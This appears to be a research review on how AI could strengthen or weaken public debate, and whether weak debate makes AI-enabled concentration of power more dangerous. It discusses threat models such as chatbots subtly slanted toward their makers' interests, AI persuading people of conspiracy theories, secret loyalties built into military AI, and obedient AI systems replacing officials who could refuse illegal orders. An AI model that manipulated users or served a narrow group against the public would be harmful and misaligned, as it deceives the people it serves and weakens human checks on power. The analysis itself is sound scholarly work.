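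A weekend like that is expensive, but AI might make deliberation cheaper. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system that mediates between people who disagree. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. The system drafts statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the most widely acceptable one. The system then revises that statement in response to the members' criticisms.

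In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, and nobody in the groups stood to lose power. The researchers measured opinions at the end of the sessions, so we don't know whether the agreement lasted.

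AI can also help individual people question their false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then discussed that evidence with them over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

This effect lasted better than those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, perhaps because the chatbot addressed each person's own reasons, or because the effect was measured after two months rather than ten. But the same method can do harm. In other experiments, AI systems have persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

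### Checking claims and investigating

Tools that help people check claims already affect what they share. On X, volunteers write Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a post got 46% fewer reposts once a note appeared. Many notes arrive after most people have seen the post, so the total effect is much smaller. In 2025 X began letting AI systems draft notes, which people still rate. This could make notes appear sooner.

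Other tools attach a record to a photograph showing which device took it and how someone later edited it. These records can support a true claim about where a picture came from, but a missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake.

AI search could also introduce readers to stories they would have missed. In autumn 2024, the Washington Post randomly gave some readers an AI answer above its search results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared 10,922 of these readers with 26,639 who got only ordinary search results, and found that the AI answers spread readers' collective attention more widely and gave them more information in common. The test covered only the newspaper's own articles, so it doesn't show what happens when chatbots draw on the whole internet.

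Reporters can use AI to search more material than they could review by hand. In 2023 The New York Times trained a system to find bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza. Its reporters then checked the results and identified more than 200 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. The same approach could help a small newsroom compare hundreds of data-centre permits. But nobody seems to have measured whether newsrooms with AI publish more investigations or employ fewer people.

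### Forethought's hopes and fears

The think tank Forethought has listed ways AI could improve or degrade people's collective understanding of the world. Almost everything on the list is a proposal or conjecture, but other researchers have tested parts of it.

| Possible effect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| **Improvements** | |
| Tools that flag misleading content, trace claims and show people's track records | Proposal, though Community Notes is a simpler version with a measured effect |
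| Cheap forecasts, scenario planning and searches of public information | Proposal |
| Personal tutors, briefings for decision-makers and tools for reflection | Proposal |
| More time and money for people to think | Conjecture |
| **Unintended harm** | |
| Events and catchy ideas move too fast for people to keep up | Conjecture |
| Plausible errors and fabricated evidence become common | Error rates measured, effect on debate not |
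| Fear and confusion prevent clear thinking | Conjecture |
| People trust poor tools or stop thinking critically | Conjecture, though people in persuasion experiments rarely noticed false claims |
| People retreat into separate information bubbles | Conjecture, and the Washington Post test points the other way |
| **Deliberate harm** | |
| Tailored propaganda and subtly biased models | Measured in experiments and model tests, effect on politics not |
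| Floods of content that cast doubt or hide important facts | Fake comment campaigns documented, effect on decisions unknown |
| Surveillance that makes people afraid to speak | Conjecture about AI's added effect |

Forethought argues that early choices matter because both improvement and decline could be self-reinforcing. People with good tools can recognise better ones, while false material can end up in the training data of the next models. Deception used to require many willing helpers, and people had time to adapt to it. AI could reduce both the need for helpers and the time to adapt.

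Whether that leads to an extreme result depends partly on whether honest tools are harder to defeat than dishonest ones. Forethought suggests they could be, because a reliable record of where a claim came from is hard to fake. Persuasion faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, which suggests that a single burst of propaganda would not permanently distort people's views.

### From experiments to real politics

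Few of these effects have been visible in real politics. Researchers have measured how much Community Notes reduce sharing, and investigators have counted fake comments, but neither result shows that anyone voted differently. Publishers are losing clicks, but no study appears to have linked that loss to a particular investigation that a newspaper could no longer afford.

The evidence on persuasion and AI mediation comes from volunteers, who mostly discussed subjects other than AI. Nobody has measured whether a chatbot's bias towards its maker changes what users think of AI regulation, or whether years of asking chatbots about politics change people's views.

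A weak effect on many people could matter as much as a strong one on a few. Suppose a campaign's AI moves 1% of voters by 12.9 points, while a popular chatbot's slant moves 10% of them by 1.3 points. Each would shift average opinion by about 0.13 points. A rival campaign could push back against the campaign's AI, but might never notice the chatbot's slant. Slants in competing chatbots could cancel out, though not if their makers all wanted the same thing, such as lighter regulation. AI companies are best placed to measure such effects, because they have records of what their users ask and how their models answer.

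## Does weak public debate make concentrated AI power more dangerous?

Evidence from coups, bribery and local newspapers suggests that powerful people are harder to check where public debate is weak. It is less certain that weak debate helps them gain power in the first place. All of this evidence comes from governments that needed human soldiers, judges and officials, so it may not apply to a government or company that has replaced them with AI.

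### What the claim means

Rose Hadshar makes the most detailed case for linking public debate to concentrated AI power in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile (written April 2025, updated December 2025). She describes three ways a small group could come to control the most important decisions. It could use AI to seize institutions such as the army, become so rich that institutions no longer restrain it, or interfere with other people's ability to understand events and act together. She calls this interference the least studied of the three and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration alone, but she worries that it would stop people from resisting the other two.

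Hadshar (2025) illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. In her story, a council that Apex partly controls directs most American AI work by 2032. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power for the country's AI. The council's economic models predict disaster if he does, and people who ask their AI advisers hear that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal fails without anyone using force.

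Saying that weak debate makes concentrated AI power more dangerous could mean any of these:

- Power is more likely to become concentrated.
- Other people are less able to check those who hold it.
- Those who hold it are more likely to use it badly.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. A company might take the lead through a technical breakthrough that no public debate would have prevented, and still have to obey the courts. A dictator whom nobody can check might happen to rule kindly. The claim about checks applies only before power becomes so concentrated that nobody can check it, because after that point debate can no longer help.

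### Why people who agree may not act

Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today. In a December 2025 interview with Hadshar, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked why this majority wouldn't simply win. One reason is that its members have to act together. If only one judge rules against a president, she may lose her job, and the president may ignore the ruling. If hundreds of judges, officials and army officers refuse to cooperate, he can't easily punish them all. Each person's decision therefore depends on what they expect others to do.

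In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave a simple model of such decisions. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

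If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one participant. Yet the two crowds want almost exactly the same things. Similarly, someone who sees a single official resist an illegal order could easily conclude that the other officials approve of the order, when they may only be waiting for more people to resist first.

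Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe an even more frustrating case, in which all 100 people have a threshold of 1. Everyone would act if one other person did, but nobody starts. This group fails to act even though its members are far more willing than those of Granovetter's crowd, which rioted with an average threshold of 49.5.

Their simulations also show that Granovetter's riot is less fragile if people are slightly unpredictable. Instead of a fixed threshold, they gave each person a probability of acting:

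p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold as a percentage of the group, L is the percentage already acting, and m is how strictly people stick to their thresholds. When m is 0.2, one of the values they used, a person with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of acting when only 1% of the group has. Somebody soon acts early and others follow, so the large difference between nearly identical crowds mostly disappears. Resistance to a real government may therefore depend less on one person than Granovetter's example suggests. But officials who could go to prison for acting too early have a strong reason to stick to their thresholds.

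### What open debate adds

Officials in different ministries can't see each other the way Granovetter's rioters can, so they depend on news and conversation to learn what others are doing. Suppose 100 officials receive an illegal order. Ten would refuse it alone, and the other 90 have thresholds from 1 to 90, meaning the number of refusals each must see before joining. If every refusal becomes public, the first ten bring in ten more, those 20 bring in another ten, and so on until all 100 refuse. If censors hide half of the refusals, the others see only five of the first ten, so only five more join. The resistance stops at 19 people, even though opinions of the order are the same in both cases.

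Debate also lets people say what they would do. In Granovetter's second crowd, the two people with a threshold of 2 could agree to act together. Each would then have two companions, the other and the person who broke the window, and everyone else would follow, so one conversation would raise the number of rioters from 1 to 100. Strangers can have the same kind of conversation in public, for instance when a judge says that she will resign if her colleagues do.

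Experiments confirm that beliefs about other people affect behaviour, but not always in the direction Granovetter assumed. In Saudi Arabia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most young married men supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%.

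Publicising resistance can sometimes reduce it. In a study of about 1,200 students in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) told some of them how many of their fellow students planned to join a pro-democracy march. Those who learned that more planned to go than they had expected became less likely to go themselves, perhaps because they felt less needed. The march was an annual event with police permission, so safety in numbers probably mattered less to the students than it would to an official defying a president.

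Coordination can also remove a check on power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and gave little explanation. Employees threatened in a letter to leave, and the number of signatures soon rose from about 500 to more than 700, out of some 770 employees. Altman was back within five days. The employees could see each other's commitments, as the threshold model requires, but they knew little about the board's reasons. They also expected to make money from a planned share sale. Open debate would have required the board to explain itself, though the outcome might have been the same.

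### Coups and radio stations

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that coups are coordination games in which most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting each other, so they support whichever side they think the rest will support. Plotters seize broadcasting stations to announce that they have already won, and if enough officers believe them and fall in line, the coup succeeds.

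This helps explain why very small forces sometimes succeed. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. It also lists Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba. But French troops restored him within days, in February 1964. Convincing local officers that the coup had succeeded didn't help against the French, who could act without guessing what those officers would do.

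The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how a failure to control information can hurt plotters. They had tanks, the secret police and state television on their side. But on the first evening, the main news programme showed Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, standing on a tank and calling for resistance. Soldiers and officials across the country could see that the outcome was in doubt, and the coup collapsed two days later.

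Coups are good evidence that information can decide whether a seizure of power succeeds. They are weaker evidence about public debate in general, because plotters may need to control only a few channels for a few hours. A country with lively newspapers could still fall to a coup if its officers believed the plotters' broadcasts. Coups are also extremely rare in established democracies, where people who want more power usually take it gradually.

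### What would-be autocrats attack first

Democratic backsliding happens when those in power gradually weaken elections, courts, legislatures or press freedom. If weak public debate makes backsliding easier, we might expect leaders to attack the press early. Hadshar reports in a short note, *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, that researchers disagree about whether they do. Vanessa Boese and colleagues find that freedom of expression and civil society usually decline first. Yuko Sato and colleagues find that leaders weaken courts and legislatures first, then the media, and finally elections. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt describe leaders who take over the courts and law enforcement, then hamper the opposition, and then rewrite the rules.

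Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in method. Levitsky and Ziblatt compare histories of particular countries, while the other two teams use data from V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project in which experts rate each country's institutions every year. Experts may notice a closed newspaper sooner than a court slowly filling with loyal judges. V-Dem also treats freedom of expression as part of democracy, so a decline in press freedom can count as backsliding even if nothing else changes.

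Even if we knew the order in which leaders attack institutions, we couldn't tell from it which institution mattered most. A leader might attack newspapers first because they are the weakest opponents, or courts first because they protect newspapers.

In a note, Hadshar instead lists four routes to democratic backsliding identified by Rachel Beatty Riedl and colleagues, and asks which would still work if everyone understood their own interests.

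| Route | Examples | Could an informed public block it? |
|---|---|---|
| A strong party captures the legislature | India, Turkey, Hungary | Yes, unless most people gain from it |
| A populist president uses popular support to override other institutions | Venezuela | Yes, unless most people gain from it |
| The executive seizes power while opponents and institutions are weak | Tunisia, Brazil | Only if people see it coming |
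| Elites collude | Indonesia, Guatemala | Not reliably |

The last column is Hadshar's reasoning, not something researchers observed in these countries. She wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately gave only the case in favour. Her argument also assumes that people who understand their interests will vote accordingly. Voters in Hungary and Turkey repeatedly re-elected the leaders who weakened their countries' institutions, and it is hard to tell how many were misinformed and how many liked the results.

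### The price of a television station

In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed politicians, judges and television owners, and kept receipts and videotapes. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) to compare what he paid to disable each check on the government. A television owner typically received about 100 times as much as a politician, and a judge received slightly less than a politician. Montesinos paid one channel several times as much as all the opposition politicians together.

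McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on Montesinos. He needed only a majority in Congress, so if one politician asked for too much, he could bribe another. But a single independent channel could inform the whole country, so he had to bribe the owners of every major channel, and each could demand more. The size of the bribes may overstate television's importance, however, because a rich owner would be unlikely to risk his business for a sum that a judge would accept.

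Montesinos didn't bribe Channel N, a small cable channel, and in September 2000 it broadcast a video of him handing $15,000 to an opposition congressman who had switched sides. Other channels repeated it, and two days later Fujimori announced that he would call new elections. By the end of November he had fled to Japan and lost the presidency. Many Peruvians had already suspected bribery, but after the broadcast each knew that everyone else had seen the evidence too. A disputed election that spring had already weakened Fujimori, so the video may have hastened his fall without being its only cause.

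Evidence from Peru supports two of the three claims. Montesinos wanted control of television because it helped the government escape other checks, and the regime used that freedom to enrich its members. But Fujimori first won power in a free election and closed Congress in 1992, before most of the recorded bribes.

### Local newspapers and the use of power

In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), James Snyder and David Strömberg tested whether newspaper coverage changes what American politicians do. Newspapers tend to serve a city or county, while congressional districts often cut across several. For each newspaper in a district, they multiplied its share of the district's newspaper sales by the share of its readers who lived there, then added up the results.

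Suppose a newspaper accounts for 80% of newspaper sales in a district. If 90% of its readers live there, it contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the district's score. If only 10% do, it contributes 0.08, and its editor has little reason to write about that district's representative.

In districts with low scores, newspapers covered the representative less and voters knew less about them. These representatives testified at fewer hearings, voted with their party leaders more often and brought home less federal money. Scores depend largely on where the boundaries happen to fall, so bad politicians probably didn't cause the poor coverage.

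Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) found a similar pattern in data from 16 Indian states for 1958 to 1992. When harvests failed or floods struck, governments provided more food and relief in states where more people read newspapers. Education may explain part of this, since newspaper readers may also be better at making demands of officials.

Weak public debate can also leave people in power misinformed. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and no independent press existed to contradict them. The economist Amartya Sen argues that this left the government unaware of how little food there was. An AI company's leaders could be similarly misinformed if nobody outside the company could tell them what harm their systems were doing.

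All these studies concern government services, and the American and Indian officials had to face elections. The studies are good evidence that debate improves how such officials use limited powers, but it is much less certain that newspapers could restrain someone who no longer needed votes.

### Finding out too late

Debate can't stop a seizure of power that people discover only after it has succeeded. Hadshar concedes in her note that an executive could become strong enough to act despite being unpopular, but she asks why people wouldn't have seen this coming and organised against it.

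Secrecy is one possible reason weak public debate could make concentrated AI power more dangerous. The federal government's role in deciding who may use the newest AI models became news in 2026 only after officials had apparently begun making those decisions. That power is limited and Congress could still take it away, but a secret loyalty in military AI might be impossible to undo by the time anyone found it.

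The speed of AI progress also matters. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that very rapid progress could overtake institutions that work at human speed. She expects the control of information to matter more if progress is slower, because turning that control into power takes time. The objection about accomplished facts is therefore strongest under forecasts of the fastest progress, which are also the hardest to test.

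Early debate could still prepare defences against a sudden seizure of power. Hadshar wants laws that require companies to disclose what their AI systems can do and how they are using them, and that give whistleblowers stronger protection. Laws like these have to be in place before an emergency, and legislators are unlikely to pass them unless enough people have already heard of the danger.

### When rulers no longer need people

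The most serious objection is that people might understand what is happening and still be unable to do anything about it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI takes over these roles, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests without anyone planning it. Each change could speed up the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money lobbying for laws that help them replace more.

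Suppose a president needs 70 of 100 officials to carry out an illegal order. If 31 refuse, the order fails. Now suppose obedient AI systems replace 80 of the officials. The president then has more help than he needs, even if better public debate persuades all 20 remaining officials to refuse.

The OpenAI employees who brought Altman back had leverage because the company could not easily replace them. If AI systems had been doing most of their work, the board might have let them leave.

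Hadshar supports the argument with a comparison to oil-rich countries, whose governments depend less on taxing their citizens. By her rough estimates, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Only Norway is a democracy, but three rough figures aren't enough to show why. It may be because Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, in which case other established democracies might survive automation too. Or it may be because 30% isn't enough to free a government from its taxpayers. In that case, established democracies might not survive automation, since AI companies could eventually provide nearly all government revenue.

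In the interview, Qureshi pointed out that retired and unemployed people keep their votes in wealthy democracies, so political rights can't depend only on being economically useful. Hadshar agreed that values matter, but replied that most of the world's people don't live in democracies and that she wouldn't want to rely on the goodwill of whoever controls AI. Elections could also continue but lose their importance, with candidates competing over how much money to hand out while a few people make the larger decisions elsewhere.

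If people do lose their leverage, public debate matters more beforehand, while they can still strike, resign or refuse orders. Some may even gain leverage for a time. Manual workers, for example, could earn more if AI takes over office work first.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest training AI systems to obey the law, so that they would refuse a president's illegal orders when there are no longer humans in place to do so. Someone would have to ensure that the training worked and that nobody could secretly reverse it. Public debate could help decide who does these checks, but it couldn't replace them.

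### Popular leaders and colluding elites

Majorities sometimes want one person to have more power. When Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in 1992, polls found that about 80% of Peruvians approved. In 2017 Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries about a system in which a strong leader can make decisions without interference from parliament or courts. The median share who called it good was 26%, but in India it was 55%.

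Better information doesn't necessarily change this. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings by the other party's judges. Holding such a position lost a candidate only about 12% of their votes on average, even though respondents could read what the candidate proposed. A voter who cares more about taxes or immigration may knowingly accept the damage to democracy.

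Hadshar replies that an informed public would block concentration unless it really served the majority's interests. She also worries that AI could generate so much wealth that people would give up political power for a share of it. This might be a mistake, particularly on their children's behalf, but they wouldn't necessarily be misinformed. Open debate helps majorities get what they want, which could be a strong leader.

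Elites could also collude against the public. A president might favour an AI company that helps him stay in office, and both could buy off rivals. Collusion is easier in secret, so publicity can sometimes break it, as the video did in Peru. Elites also have reason to distrust each other, since whoever won total control would no longer need allies. But people who are getting rich may not look closely at who is gaining power, and Hadshar doubts they could easily tell a dangerous deal from ordinary corruption.

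### Can anyone improve public debate?

Even if weak debate is dangerous, it may be too hard to fix. Hadshar is more hopeful than her critics because people can build tools for checking facts or making forecasts without waiting for a new law. She also argues that not everyone needs to use them. A tool that searches public records could expose a secret deal even if only a few journalists used it, and better analysis could help a court even if most voters never heard about the analysis.

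Companies and governments may have better tools than citizens, because they have more data and computing power and may keep the best models to themselves. Software that helps citizens organise could also help people plan a coup. The experiments on AI and public debate measured beliefs, sharing and agreement, but didn't test whether any tool makes it harder for someone to gain or keep power.

Hadshar warns that discussing the danger could also give ambitious people ideas, or lead rivals to seize power because they fear that someone else will. It could turn the subject into a party dispute and break up the broad coalition she hopes for. She originally wrote a profile about coups, then changed the subject to power concentration, partly because it sounded less provocative.

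80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on extreme AI-enabled concentration of power and, as of September 2025, of only one public grant programme, worth $4 million. With so little work done, it is hard to tell whether improving public debate is impractical or just neglected.

### Has democracy ever controlled private wealth?

Some critics doubt that there is much democratic control for AI to destroy. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that democracies give people equal votes while protecting great inequalities of wealth. He cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote in 1944 that American voters were "powerless against owners" despite universal suffrage. Veitch thinks democratic states normally work this way, so it is a delusion to expect them to restrain AI companies.

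Polanyi's description was too strong even when he wrote it. In 1944 the top American income tax rate was 94%, although the country was at war and very few people paid it. Voters and their representatives had also passed antitrust and labour laws that owners strongly opposed.

The history of Standard Oil gives some support to each side. The journalist Ida Tarbell exposed the company's methods in a series of articles from 1902 to 1904, and the Supreme Court broke up the company in 1911. But its founder, John D. Rockefeller, became even richer as shares in the separate companies rose. Public exposure may have helped limit Standard Oil's control of its market without doing much to limit Rockefeller's wealth.

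Veitch also argues that advanced AI is becoming a form of power that law can't reach, including in authoritarian states, because autonomous systems do not respond to punishment. But governments can still punish the people who build such systems, seize their computers or cut off their electricity. His article gives no evidence that these measures have stopped working, though they could become harder to use once a government depends on the systems.

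### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The best-supported claim is that weak public debate makes concentrated power harder to check. In Peru and in coups, people who controlled information could prevent others from resisting together. The same should apply to AI as long as companies need engineers and presidents need officials, because to resist together, those people also have to know what is happening and whether their colleagues will object.

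The studies of newspapers support the claim that debate affects how officials use power. But most AI company leaders answer to investors or a board instead of voters. Publicity could still drive away customers or staff, or lead to new laws, but nobody seems to have tested whether AI companies behave better where news coverage is stronger.

The claim that weak debate causes power to concentrate has the least support. Researchers disagree about the order in which backsliding happens, and much of the concentration in AI has other causes, such as the cost of training models. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that xAI's Grok 4 cost $480 million to train. Debate could lead to laws that limit the advantages of the few companies able to spend that much, but it wouldn't make training cheap.

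Forecasts of the worst outcomes also depend on AI replacing most workers and soldiers, remaining loyal to a few people, and doing so before anyone could respond. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration, only about the more moderate kind that already exists.

Researchers could start testing the loss-of-leverage argument before those forecasts come true. If the argument is right, employees' petitions and threats to resign should become less effective as AI companies automate more of their own work. A study would need to record failed demands as well as famous successes, and to separate the effect of automation from other reasons employees lose bargaining power, such as a weak job market.
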